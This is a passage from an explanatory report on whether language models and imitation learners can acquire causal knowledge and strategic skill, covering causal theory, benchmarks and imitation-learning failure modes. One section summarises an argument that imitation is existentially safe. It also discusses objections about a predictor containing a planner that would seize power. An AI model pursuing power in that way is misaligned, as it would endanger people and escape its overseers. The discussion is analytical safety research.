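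Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this situation is normal. In their terms, a level collapses into the one below if every model that matches the true one on the lower level also matches it on the higher. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that this almost never happens, meaning that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of containing a collapse. There are exceptions, such as a coin toss x and a variable y that copies it, where experiments settle the counterfactuals too. But the exceptions only occur between intervention and counterfactual. Intervention never collapses into association, because for every model there is another with all the same associations but a different effect for some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) confirms this.

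Records can still give us information about effects, which is why the word "some" in the theorem matters. In the first shop's log, 18% of all weeks had both a discount and good sales, and those weeks would have gone just as well if the discount had been compulsory. Half the weeks had no discount, and with a compulsory one, anywhere from none to all of those weeks might have gone well. So a compulsory discount must produce good sales in 18% to 68% of weeks, which is a wide range but still rules out some possibilities.

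The theorem also concerns only what associations show without added assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues say in a footnote that it is not a general impossibility result for causal inference, and much of their chapter covers ways to infer effects from associations and a few assumptions. In the first shop, it was enough to record the season and assume that nothing else influenced both discounts and sales. Bareinboim (2025) describes causal inference as an engine that takes a question, assumptions and data, and determines whether they are enough to produce an answer.

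### Learning effects without acting

The adjustment formula works only if the log includes every important factor that influenced both the choice and the result, and some discounts in both seasons. If the manager had never discounted in high season, we couldn't calculate the 0.9 from the log. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* calls these conditions no unmeasured confounding and positivity. Positivity is close to what this report calls coverage. Adjusting for more factors isn't always better. If the log records how many people came in, adjusting for that number would hide any effect the discount had by bringing more people in.

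A predictive model can adjust without anyone telling it to. If it sees the shop's whole history, dates and weather included, its prediction of what follows a discount in July is already a prediction for July. That prediction is a true causal effect wherever the history contains everything that influenced both the discount and the sales. The trouble comes from things the manager knew and never wrote down, like the coach party she saw parking outside just before she decided against a discount. (A model that then acts may also mistake its own choices for evidence, which is a matter for "Does predicting skilled agents make a model a skilled agent?")

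Recorded data sometimes contain a natural experiment, in which chance affects which action someone takes. Suppose head office tosses a coin each week and, on heads, sends the manager a memo in favour of discounts. The manager discounts in 70% of memo weeks and 30% of the others, a difference of 40 points, and good sales are 4 points more common in memo weeks. The coin has nothing to do with the season and customers never see the memo, so the extra discounts must have caused the difference in sales. If discounts help about equally in both seasons, as they do here, they make good sales 4 ÷ 0.4, or 10, points more likely. This estimate is correct even if the records don't include the season.

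*Causality, Machine Learning, and Feature Selection* lists this method, called instrumental variables, along with comparisons of differences over time. If one branch starts discounting and a similar branch doesn't, the analyst can compare how much each one's sales changed. In medicine, the gene variants that people happen to inherit can serve the same purpose as the memo. *Data integration in causal inference* (Shi, Pan and Miao, 2022) reviews this method, known as Mendelian randomisation, among others.

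Records of randomised trials, such as a manager's discounts assigned by coin toss, are simpler to interpret because the success rates in the log are the causal effects. Internet companies constantly run such trials by showing two versions of a page to different visitors. However, a trial covers only the actions that were tried and the customers at the time. Shi and colleagues also review ways of combining trials with ordinary records to draw conclusions beyond those limits.

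Time order rules out some causal explanations but not a common cause. In every row of the shop's log, the discount came before the sales, so the sales can't have caused the discount. Timestamps would also distinguish two models that Bareinboim and colleagues describe, which produce identical data even though influence runs in opposite directions along a chain of three variables. But the season comes before both the discount and the sales and influences both, so the naive conclusion about the discount's effect is still wrong. Granger tests, which check whether the past of one series improves forecasts of another, have the same weakness when a common cause is missing from the data.

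All these methods require somebody to know that seasons matter, or that customers never see the memo. Pearl (2022) argued that machine learning is very good for estimating a quantity once someone has worked out which quantity to estimate, but almost useless for working that out. This seems fair for a network trained on a table of numbers, but a network trained on text may have learned about seasons from that text.

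### Passive learners and other people's experiments

Learning from passive data does not by itself rule out causal knowledge, because "passive" can mean two things. The theorem is about data that are passive in the sense of belonging to the first level. A predictive model's data are passive in the sense that the learner had no part in producing them, and such data can belong to any level. For example, a log of ordinary business decisions is first-level data, even though it records many actions, because the manager's reasons for acting may also affect sales. A log of discounts assigned by coin toss is second-level data, even if the learner did not assign them.

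Text also contains conclusions about cause and effect. A trade magazine might report the results of a discount trial, and a statistics textbook might explain how seasonal changes can confound comparisons. A model trained on both could take its assumptions from the text and its numbers from the shop's log. Human analysts work in much the same way, since most of them learned about confounding from others.

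In 2018, Pearl maintained that machine learning was stuck on the first level. When Mackenzie asked him in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023) whether ChatGPT had changed his assessment, Pearl replied that the restriction no longer holds when the data are text, since text may contain information from the two higher levels. He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two riflemen on a signal would have lived if the first had held his fire. After some prompting, it gave what he called an A+ answer, that the second rifleman's shot would have been enough to kill the prisoner. Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own, and said it would need prompting again for a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

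He didn't think practice solves the problem either, and put reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". He said a program that has played many games of chess can tell which of two moves is more likely to lead to checkmate, but can infer nothing about a third move it hasn't tried, or about the effect of two actions together. This underrates modern game-playing programs, whose networks choose well in positions they have never seen. But his argument does count against the view that acting is enough. Practice shows the results of particular actions, but a system needs some kind of model to predict the results of untried ones, just as a reader does.

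### Are language models causal parrots?

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept that text opens what they call a loophole in the theorem, but they think models use it only to recite what they have read. In their view, a person who learns that higher places are colder by analysing measurements from many mountains understands the fact, while a person who reads it on Wikipedia merely knows it. Text also contains false claims, which a model that only recites will pick up along with the true ones.

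Zečević and colleagues' formal account uses two structural causal models (SCMs). The first describes some part of the world, such as the weather. The second, which they call a meta SCM, includes causal facts about the first among its variables. It might, for example, describe the process that produces writing about the weather. Observations of the second model can then answer questions about interventions in the first. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers causal questions correctly only because the relevant facts were in its training data and repeating them lowered the training loss. If so, a model could not correctly answer questions about causal relationships that nobody had written about.

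They don't claim to have proved this. A proof would require identifying the meta model behind the training text and showing that the causal facts were the answers that best reduced the loss. They consider both steps infeasible or at least extremely difficult. They also cite the causal hierarchy theorem as a reason why no model can draw causal conclusions from purely observational data, but that claim is stronger than the theorem supports.

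Some of their own results are hard to reconcile with the conjecture. They asked models twenty questions of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-3 answered 45% correctly and GPT-4 answered all of them correctly, though an earlier version of the paper was online and may have been in GPT-4's training data. They also asked six questions about causal chains involving invented things called quab, blaong and wahrg. GPT-3 got none right and GPT-4 got all six. Because these things were invented, GPT-4 can't have been reciting facts about them, though it may have been reciting the general rule that causes form chains. But a rule that works for unfamiliar causes is much of what a strategist needs, and people learn such rules from books too.

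*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, a study from the same year, found that models could produce correct causal arguments in a wide range of tasks and did better than existing algorithms. Zečević and colleagues replied that recall could explain the success on one of its main tests, which asks which of two variables causes the other, because the test supplied only the variables' names and no measurements. The dispute has since shifted to how much recall matters. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) points out that most scientific studies combine known variables with new ones, so a model that had merely memorised the known relationships would still save a scientist time. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models showed no preference for original sentences over paraphrases, which is evidence against word-for-word memorisation,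 although a model that only repeats what it has read could also remember the gist.

### Newer tests

A better way to test whether a model is only repeating what it has read is to ask about causes it can't have read about. CLadder, a set of about 10,000 questions from 2023, uses invented variables and stories that contradict common knowledge. A program computes the correct answers from a formal causal model. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports that on a sample of 100 questions, DeepSeek-R1 answered 92.0% correctly, OpenAI's o3-mini 92.2% and its o1 89.0%, well above GPT-4. All three are reasoning models, so their scores may come from practice at solving problems as well as from reading.

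*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) generated new questions of the same kind and reported the results by question type. The questions are yes-or-no, so guessing gets about half of them right. GPT-3.5 scored 55.5% overall, and GPT-5.2, in its default setting, scored 76.3%. GPT-5.2 scored 94.2% on questions about the average effect of a treatment, like the shop owner's question about discounts. It scored 62.2% on one type of counterfactual, which fits the argument in *Better Think Thrice* (2026) that counterfactuals show the models' weakness most clearly. On collider bias, where a correlation appears only because of how someone selected the records, it scored 50.7%, about the same as guessing.

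CLadder's questions also supply the causal diagram and the numbers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) objects that such questions don't require judging whether the evidence justifies a causal conclusion at all, as real decisions do. In the shop example, the hard part was noticing that the season was missing.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to that. Its worlds are described as realistic settings, such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward, and a hidden causal model generates all the data. When the question named the effect to look for, nine of 17 models scored at least 96% in at least one version of the test. On harder questions, such as choosing a treatment that helps without harming a protected group, models that guessed without any data scored between 38% and 58%, while the best model that could collect data scored 94%. The comparison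 is rough because the models without data faced a larger set of questions, but the gap is too big for recall to explain.

The models did much worse when they had to diagnose a failing system themselves. Chen and colleagues assigned each control's causal role at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses didn't help. A model had 15 experiments to find a working fix and explain the cause. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of these worlds and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was among the best at answering the questions, succeeded in fewer than 4%. Choosing the experiments was a large part of the difficulty, as discussed in "Can a model learn how to experiment from records of experiments?"

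In one group of worlds, as in the discount example, the records suggest moving a control in the wrong direction. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in 56% of these worlds and Opus 5.5 in 38%. No model fixed more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes. Some failures had more to do with memory than causal reasoning, because the models normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full history instead, its overall success rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%.

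## Does predicting skilled agents make a model a skilled agent?

If a network can predict what a good shop manager would do next, a short program can make it act as one. The program gives the network the shop's history, draws an action from the predicted probabilities, carries it out, adds the action and its result to the history, and repeats. No step computes what an action will cause. If the loop worked well enough, it would refute the sceptical argument's first premise, that strategy needs causal knowledge.

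The owner can also ask for a particular kind of manager. Developers sometimes put a high-reward marker at the start of each successful record, and later give the network the same marker so that it predicts what people did in successful runs. But *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model that predicts an expert well usually makes a weaker agent than the expert. More data helps with only some of the reasons for this.

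### Small errors that grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how badly copying can go over a long task. Suppose the task has T steps, and the network disagrees with the expert at an average rate of ε per step, measured in situations that the expert's own actions led to. Until its first mistake, the network stays in situations of that kind. So the chance that its first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t, its error rate at that step. After the mistake it may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case every later action is wrong too. That makes T − t + 1 mistakes, which is never more than T. Adding up the possibilities gives

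expected mistakes ≤ Σ_t ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ_t ε_t = T × Tε = T²ε

For example, suppose the network places one order a day and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of going wrong for the first time, after which every order is bad. The expected number of bad orders is about 0.5 in the first 30 days and about 59 in the first year. The year is about 12 times as long but has roughly 130 times as many bad orders. If each mistake affected only one order, the expected total for the year would be about 0.4.

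The usual remedy is to let the learner make mistakes and have the expert say how to respond. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduces a version called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's records and then attempts the task. For each situation it reaches, the expert says what they would have done. Those answers join the dataset, the learner trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. The learner's extra cost compared with the expert is then roughly uTε. Here ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

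So how good the guarantee is depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. A shop with too many umbrellas can sell them next month, so u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. But if the shop has signed a ruinous ten-year lease it can't get out of, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

The quadratic result is also a worst case. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which reviews this theory, describes a newer analysis of policies that learn by minimising the log loss, as language models do. The number of recorded runs these policies need doesn't depend on the length of the task, provided that the total penalty for a run is bounded, the policy uses the same weights at every step, and the network can represent the expert's policy. Intuitively, this is because longer runs contain more examples. With n runs of T steps, the error rate per step falls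 roughly as 1/(nT). The chance of making any mistake during a run is at most T times that, so it falls roughly as 1/n, whatever the length of the run.

Real experts make mistakes, though. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study an expert who acts arbitrarily with probability η at each step, and a learner that tries to perform as well as the expert would without these mistakes. They prove that the number of records the learner needs can grow exponentially with the task's length T, in proportion to 1/(1 − η)^T. If the expert makes mistakes on 10% of steps, only about one 100-step run in 38,000 is free of them, so the records contain very little about how a careful expert would finish. If the learner can instead ask the same error-prone expert about situations from its own runs, the amount of data it needs grows no faster than about T². Sriraman and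 colleagues have language models in mind, since people's writing contains many small errors.

Robots have the further problem that a steering angle is always slightly off from the expert's, whereas a word or a chess move can match exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps out disturbances on its own. Their result covers every method that learns only from the expert's records, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as the policy it produces is smooth and simple. More complex policies can avoid this growth in errors, for example by committing to several actions at a time. Demonstrations that vary enough to show how the expert gets back on course can also prevent it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data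 Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses remedies of both kinds.

In practice, errors often compound only mildly. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested how many actions a robot should carry out before looking again, a choice that should depend heavily on compounding errors. These errors played a significant role only with the smallest dataset, of 100 demonstrations. Compounding error seems the least worrying of the failures for a model trained on much of the internet, because that text includes many people recovering from mistakes.

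### The brake light

More records don't help if the network has learned the wrong reason for the expert's actions. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a network that learns to drive from video recorded inside a car. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives and a pedestrian steps out, the light is off because nobody has braked, so the car doesn't stop. If the developers cover the dashboard in the training video, the network has to learn to brake for the pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

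Extra information can improve a network's predictions and yet make its driving worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in a realistic driving game. One network received an overhead view, and another also received the car's recent path. The second was better at predicting demonstrations kept out of training, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it scored 145 for distance driven, compared with 269, and had nearly twice as many collisions. Choosing between the networks by their accuracy on those demonstrations, which is the usual test, would therefore have meant choosing the worse driver.

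Past orders can mislead a network that predicts a shop's orders, as brake lights can mislead one that predicts driving. If managers mostly reorder what they ordered last week, the network can get a very low loss by copying last week's order, but it will keep buying umbrellas during a drought.

De Haan and colleagues fixed the problem with a little practice. They trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, so it could imitate a driver who used the brake light or one who ignored it. Then they ran the network with different subsets and tracked which inputs went with high rewards. On two simple control tasks, a few tens of runs were enough to find the right inputs, while a rival method that also learned by interacting needed about 1,500 on one of them. The network had already learned nearly everything from the records and needed the trials only to choose between a few explanations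 that fitted the records equally well.

Their fix has not led to a general one. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes these failures as a persistent problem in imitation learning. Its examples include robots that respond to the camera angle instead of their instructions, and driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Apart from asking the expert throughout training, which takes a lot of the expert's time, each case has needed its own remedy, and nobody has shown that a remedy for one case works on another.

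### Mistaking one's own choices for evidence

An imitator can go wrong even if its predictions are perfect. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simple game. A prize is in one of two boxes, with equal probability, and an expert who knows where it is opens the correct box. A network learns from recordings of the expert that leave out what the expert knew. In these recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

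As an observer, the network should conclude from the expert's choice of the left door that the prize is there:

P(prize left | expert opens left) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

Now the network plays. It gives each door a probability of 50%, and the program happens to draw the left one. The history now contains a choice of the left door, just as it would if the expert had chosen, so the network predicts a prize with probability 1. But a random draw has nothing to do with where the prize is. The correct answer treats the choice as an intervention:

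P(prize left | do(open left)) = 0.5

Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. It does no harm in a game with one move, but it can mislead a system with more decisions to make. The shop manager in the earlier example saw a coach party parking and decided against a discount. The network copies her by deciding against a discount on some days, more or less at random. It may then predict a busy afternoon and order sandwiches for a coach party when none has arrived.

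Seeing the results of its actions may not correct the imitator's error. Ortega and colleagues also simulate a game with five slot machines, in which the best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, to a third of what they were (0.25/0.75). But if the imitator also counts its own choice as if the expert had made it, that multiplies the odds by six (0.6/0.1). Together, the two updates double the odds, so the imitator becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it. In one simulated run, an imitator of this kind played the same bad machine in 19 out of 20 rounds and won five times.

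The correction is to learn from the results of one's actions and never from the actions themselves. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the result, the system should update its probabilities by

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Ordinary prediction would also multiply by P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen a, and this extra factor causes the problem. To choose its next action, the system samples a value of θ from its current probabilities and does what the expert would do if that value were correct. In the simulations, imitators that followed this rule tried several machines and then mostly settled on the best.

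A network can learn to behave this way without anyone writing out the formula, but it needs an expert to correct it during training. The network makes a choice, the expert reveals what they would have done, and training raises the probability of the expert's answer. The run then continues from the network's choice. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching. Like DAgger, it needs an expert who is available to answer. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) found that such corrections helped most when the expert had much more information than the learner, as we would expect if they work partly by removing self-delusion.

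Ortega and colleagues considered the problem open when only fixed records are available. Suppose the record shows the expert opening the left door, and the network picks the right-hand one. The record can't show what would have happened next. A different record in which the expert opened the right-hand door can't show it either, because in that one the prize was on the right. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, since they all leave out the same fact. An assumption about what the expert knew would help, just as the shop's analyst needed to know about the season.

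How much this matters for language models depends on how much the text reveals. If the manager's log mentions the coach party, there is no hidden fact to be deluded about. Douglas and colleagues give an example where the text doesn't reveal the answer. Someone asks a model who wrote a research paper, and the model guesses "Maxwell". People who write an author's name usually know it, so once the name is in the text, the model continues as if it were correct.

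### Underrating its own later moves

Self-delusion involves hidden facts about the world, but Douglas and colleagues add a failure that involves the agent itself, predictor-policy incoherence. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart on each of three turns. The best strategy is three diamonds, which always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses.

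Suppose a network learns from players who chose at random. One in eight players played three diamonds and won. Half of all players started with a heart, and half of those won, so one in four players started with a heart and won. Winners who started with a heart therefore outnumber winners who started with a diamond two to one, and the network predicts that a winner's first move is a heart with probability 2/3 and a diamond with probability 1/3.

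This is correct about the players in the data, but it is bad advice for the network. After a diamond, the network would always choose two more diamonds, because nobody won any other way. Its first move makes sense only for a player who is likely to blunder later. In the shop, opening a second branch might be a great idea for a manager who can run two. But if most managers in the records opened one and ran it badly, a network asked to imitate a profitable manager will tend to avoid opening one, even if it would have run the branch well.

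Training the network on the games it has played and won fixes this. In the first round, it starts with a diamond a third of the time and wins all of those games, and it starts with a heart two thirds of the time and wins half of those. The winning games are therefore evenly split between diamond and heart starts, so training on them raises the probability of starting with a diamond to 1/2. The next three rounds raise it to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in tasks with a fixed length and a finite number of situations, repeating this process leads towards an optimal policy as long as the original policy gave every action a nonzero probability.

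They also ran two small experiments. In one, a padlock had 15 switches and a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were always the same, and the last five changed from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so the lock always opened once they had set the last switches. A network trained on their records predicted success after its own guesses too. Training it on its own attempts, with failures labelled, cut a measure of this delusion from 1.386 to 0.177, but the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The extra training removed most of the false confidence, but the network still had no way of knowing the full code. A network trained only on random attempts opened 0.05% of locks, so the experts' records helped a great deal despite the delusion.

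The other experiment used noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random, with a win scoring 1 and a draw 0.5. A network trained on every possible game and prompted for a win averaged 0.71 when it moved first. Two rounds of training on its own games raised this to 0.83. Its average when moving second rose from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had moved first in all of the new training games. Despite these gains, 0.83 is still far below perfect play in a very easy game.

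"Training on its own outputs" involves interaction, and so counts as practice by the definitions used here, because somebody or something has to report whether the lock opened or who won the game. In these experiments a program gave that feedback. Developers now do something similar to language models on a huge scale with reinforcement learning, which is the subject of "How much of a language-model agent's strategy comes from prediction, and how much from practice?"

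### Can an imitator beat its demonstrators?

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't settle whether any network actually surpasses the people it learns to predict. Games are a good test because the same rating scale applies to the demonstrators and the network trained to imitate them. The best-known results date from 2019 to 2024, which is old for this field, but they distinguish well between networks that surpass their demonstrators and networks that don't.

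In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on written records of online chess games. The networks saw only the moves and the final result, not the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. A network trained on games by players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500, as did one trained on players rated up to 1300. But a network trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than the best of those players.

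The first two networks beat their teachers only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how randomly the program chooses moves. At a temperature of 1, it draws moves with the probabilities the network predicted, and near zero it almost always plays the most likely move. Suppose 40% of managers would place the best order on a given day, and the other 60% would make various mistakes. A network that reproduces this mixture would be right 40% of the time, but it would be right every time if it always picked the most common order.

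The effect is like a vote among the managers, in which their individual mistakes cancel out. Zhang and colleagues prove that this step is necessary in their setting. Without it, a network that reproduces the mixture can't beat the best expert, because its average reward is the average of the experts' rewards.

The vote fails when people make the same mistake. If 60% of managers over-order umbrellas after one wet day, a model run at a low temperature will over-order nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues found that the network needed variety among the players it learned from, and they link the 1500 version's failure to a lack of variety. This way of outperforming one's teachers is therefore more modest than the extrapolation Sutskever had in mind.

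*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates three ways a model can surpass its sources. It can average away their errors, follow whichever source is best at the task, or combine their knowledge to do something none of them could. The chess result is mainly evidence for averaging. Combining knowledge matters most for strategy in unfamiliar situations.

Still, the chess networks count against the premise that strategy needs separate knowledge of causes. Their training included no explanation of what any move does, yet they played at the level of a decent club player in positions that no one had played before. They may have learned the effects of moves from the games themselves, since knowing those effects would help a network predict games well.

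A different chess network learned from a much stronger player and played much better. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and had the chess program Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, producing 15.3 billion estimates. Their network, with 270 million weights, learned to predict these estimates. It then played the move with the highest prediction, without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level.

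Against other programs, the network was rated 2299, while Stockfish was rated 2713 at the setting that had produced the training data. The network played better than nearly all of the people whose positions it had studied, but worse than the program whose judgment it was copying. Its training data also had unusually good coverage of the available actions, and that coverage was nearly complete. A shop's log shows only what happened at the price the manager chose, whereas Stockfish had scored the alternatives as well, using the rules of chess to search ahead. The network therefore shows that training can compress a lot of planning into a quick judgment, but not that the planning could have come from ordinary records.

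StarCraft II is closer to what most people mean by strategy. Players build economies and armies, can't see most of what the opponent is doing, and must keep adapting. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then trained further on a smaller set of games by much stronger players. According to *AI and Wargaming* (2020), imitation alone took it to about gold level, a middle rank. AlphaStar then trained by reinforcement learning in a league of AlphaStar agents that played one another, and the final version ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

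Practice raised AlphaStar from a competent player to a grandmaster, though all of that practice took place in software. Reinforcement learning from scratch also produced a strong player, but AlphaStar reached grandmaster level only when training started from records of human games.

AlphaStar also needed 60,000 years of play, according to the forum post *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*. The post reports a conjecture by top players that AlphaStar's results levelled off because the few hundred people good enough to face it played it repeatedly and learned to beat it. The evidence is only anecdotal, but any strategic model with frozen weights could plausibly have this weakness if its opponents talk to each other.

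### Would a very good imitator stay human-like?

Michael Cohen argues in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that better imitation should make a system more like a person. No human has ever taken over the world and killed everyone, so a system that did would be easy to tell apart from a human, and therefore a terrible imitation of one. He concludes that an advanced imitator very likely wouldn't do this if it imitated humans well enough.

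Several of the six objections Cohen answers are about where strategic behaviour could come from. One, which he attributes to Yudkowsky, is that a network that predicts people's planning must contain a planner, which would discover that seizing power serves its ends. Cohen replies that human planning is unambitious and a bit lazy, and that predicting it doesn't require a planner that would use every resource in reach. He adds that a planner inside a predictor only produces a plan. If the network has to predict what an engineer would type to get a rocket to the moon, something inside it may work out the right emails, but the network doesn't send them.

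Another objection is that training might settle on the rule "achieve X" because it is simpler than "achieve X the way a human would". Cohen answers that the network has to fit all of its data. A model in which people behave like people except in a few special contexts, where they pursue a goal perfectly, would be more complicated, and no human has ever pursued a goal that way.

I find this argument fairly convincing for a system that imitates well and does nothing else. It fits the chess networks that outplayed the humans they learned from, since they played the moves those humans favoured, with fewer blunders. The argument is weaker when a user asks for a result that nobody in the records achieved, because the system then has no human behaviour to imitate. It also offers little reassurance about a system like the final AlphaStar, which trained for reward after it had finished imitating.

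But a model can stay human-like and still be a strategic agent. People open shops, outmanoeuvre rivals and recover when a supplier goes bankrupt, and a faithful imitation of them would do the same. If Cohen is right, very good imitation would produce strategists with about human ability and ambition, which would be enough to contradict the sceptical argument.

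## Can a model learn how to experiment from records of experiments?

An imitator goes wrong when the expert acts on something the record leaves out, like the coach party outside the shop. An experimenter is safer to copy in this respect, because she also starts without the answer and her log shows each trial and its result. If a network could learn from such logs how to run its own trials, it would get around the sceptical argument's second premise, that a learner must run experiments itself to gain knowledge of causes. It would still run experiments, but only once it was in use.

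In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested whether a model can learn how to experiment from records of experiments. They compared this to becoming a scientist by reading a textbook about other people's experiments and then going into the lab.

### Copy the routine, then copy what the expert did with the results

Suppose a system has n variables, linked by causes that nobody has told the learner about. An expert intervenes on each variable in turn, then receives a goal g and picks the action that best achieves it:

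do(X₁ = x₁), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ), then the best do(Xᵢ = x) for goal g

The first part is the same routine whatever the causes turn out to be, so a network that has learned it by imitation can repeat it in a system it has never seen, without understanding its purpose. By the end of the routine, the network's input includes the result of changing every variable, which in a simple system is enough to work out what affects what. Choosing the final action is then an ordinary prediction problem, because the input contains everything the expert would need to know.

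In the shop's case, the records might come from a manager who takes over one branch after another. At each, she changes the price for a week, then the window display, then the opening hours, and then keeps whatever raised sales. A network trained on her logs could find out what raises sales at a new branch by running the same kinds of tests, even though the logs don't show what works there.

The network can train without interacting because the records already show what happened when somebody intervened, which puts them on the second level of Pearl's hierarchy. It still has to interact during use because no record contains the new branch's causes. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether interaction during use was necessary by removing the trials from both training and testing. Performance fell sharply, and it was still much lower than with the trials when the network could watch the system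 without intervening.

The set-up also largely avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described. The expert's choice of trials gives no information about the hidden causes, so the network isn't misled if it treats its own trials as the expert's.

### A link the network had never seen

The argument shows only that imitation could work. A real network might just memorise which actions usually worked in training. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues built a small environment with five variables, A to E. For each episode, a program drew a new set of causal links, with new strengths and some random noise. The expert set each variable once, to either 4 or −4, and saw how the others changed. Then the program selected one variable, and the expert took the action that would raise it most. The network learned to predict the expert's actions and took none itself during training.

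In every training episode, D had no effect on E, even indirectly, though a common cause could make the two rise and fall together. A network that had learned fixed facts about the variables would have learned that changing D does not raise E. In the test episodes, D was the strongest influence on E. Sometimes setting D was the best action, and sometimes D lay on the path between the best variable and E. The network had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so its design did not build in the assumption that D could behave like A or B.

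The network earned close to the maximum reward in both kinds of test. Since cruder strategies would also earn something, Lampinen and colleagues compared its final choices with four of them:

- Repeat whichever trial gave the target its highest value.
- Repeat whichever trial changed the target most, in the opposite direction if the target fell.
- Change the variable most strongly related to the target in the observed data.
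- Do the same after controlling for the other variables.

The network's choices matched the optimal expert's significantly more often than they matched any of these.

The result depended on how many different patterns of links the training episodes covered. The original number was 1,277. With 428, the network still coped with the new link to some extent, but with 195 it did badly and got worse as training went on. It never ran out of data, because each pattern could appear with endlessly many different strengths. Records from thousands of nearly identical branches of a chain might therefore teach a network less than records from a smaller number of very different shops. The strategy also survived some other changes. For example, a network trained only on linear effects still earned over 75% of the optimal reward when the effects became nonlinear.

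Testing every variable becomes impractical as their number grows, so scientists use background knowledge to decide which to leave out. A second version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The expert tested only those five. The network soon learned to do the same for combinations that had never appeared in training, testing each relevant variable once and ignoring the rest. This is adaptive experimentation of a sort, but the cue supplied the knowledge of which variables mattered, which takes a scientist years of study to acquire.

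### Explanations, and a model trained only on text

The next environment was a room of objects that the network saw as pixels. The objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features determined which object earned a reward, but the network wasn't told which. If the feature was shape, for example, the network earned a reward for picking up the only object with a particular shape. The network had three trials in which it could use a magic wand to change an object and then pick one up. After these came a final trial without the wand, in which each object was unique in a different way.

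Imitation worked here too, including on arrangements harder than any in the training data. But the network learned much better if it also had to predict a short explanation of each result, such as a sentence saying that the object was uniquely square and that shape was the correct feature. In another experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in all three ways, so the rewards couldn't show which one mattered. Networks later chose by whichever feature was in the explanations they had learned to predict, such as shape or texture. A wrong explanation would presumably have influenced their choices just as much.

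This matters for language models because people's writing about experiments is full of explanations. Lampinen and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. They described the game in text and put four worked examples in the prompt. Only two of the three features mattered in those examples, but the third mattered in the test. Chinchilla could find and use the new feature when the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Without either, it had some success with the familiar features but didn't generalise to the new one.

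This is direct evidence that a pure predictor can run a simple experiment and act on the result, although Chinchilla had a lot of help. It chose from lists of options, and the researchers tried ten sets of examples and kept the one that worked best on practice games with the familiar features.

The examples also had to follow a fixed routine of colour, then shape, then texture. In a variant, the demonstrator stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer. When texture was the new feature, the examples therefore never showed anyone testing texture or failing twice in a row, and Chinchilla did much worse. It seems to have learned the procedure without much of the reason for it, since someone who understood why they had tested colour and shape would have tried texture next.

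### The ideal demonstrator

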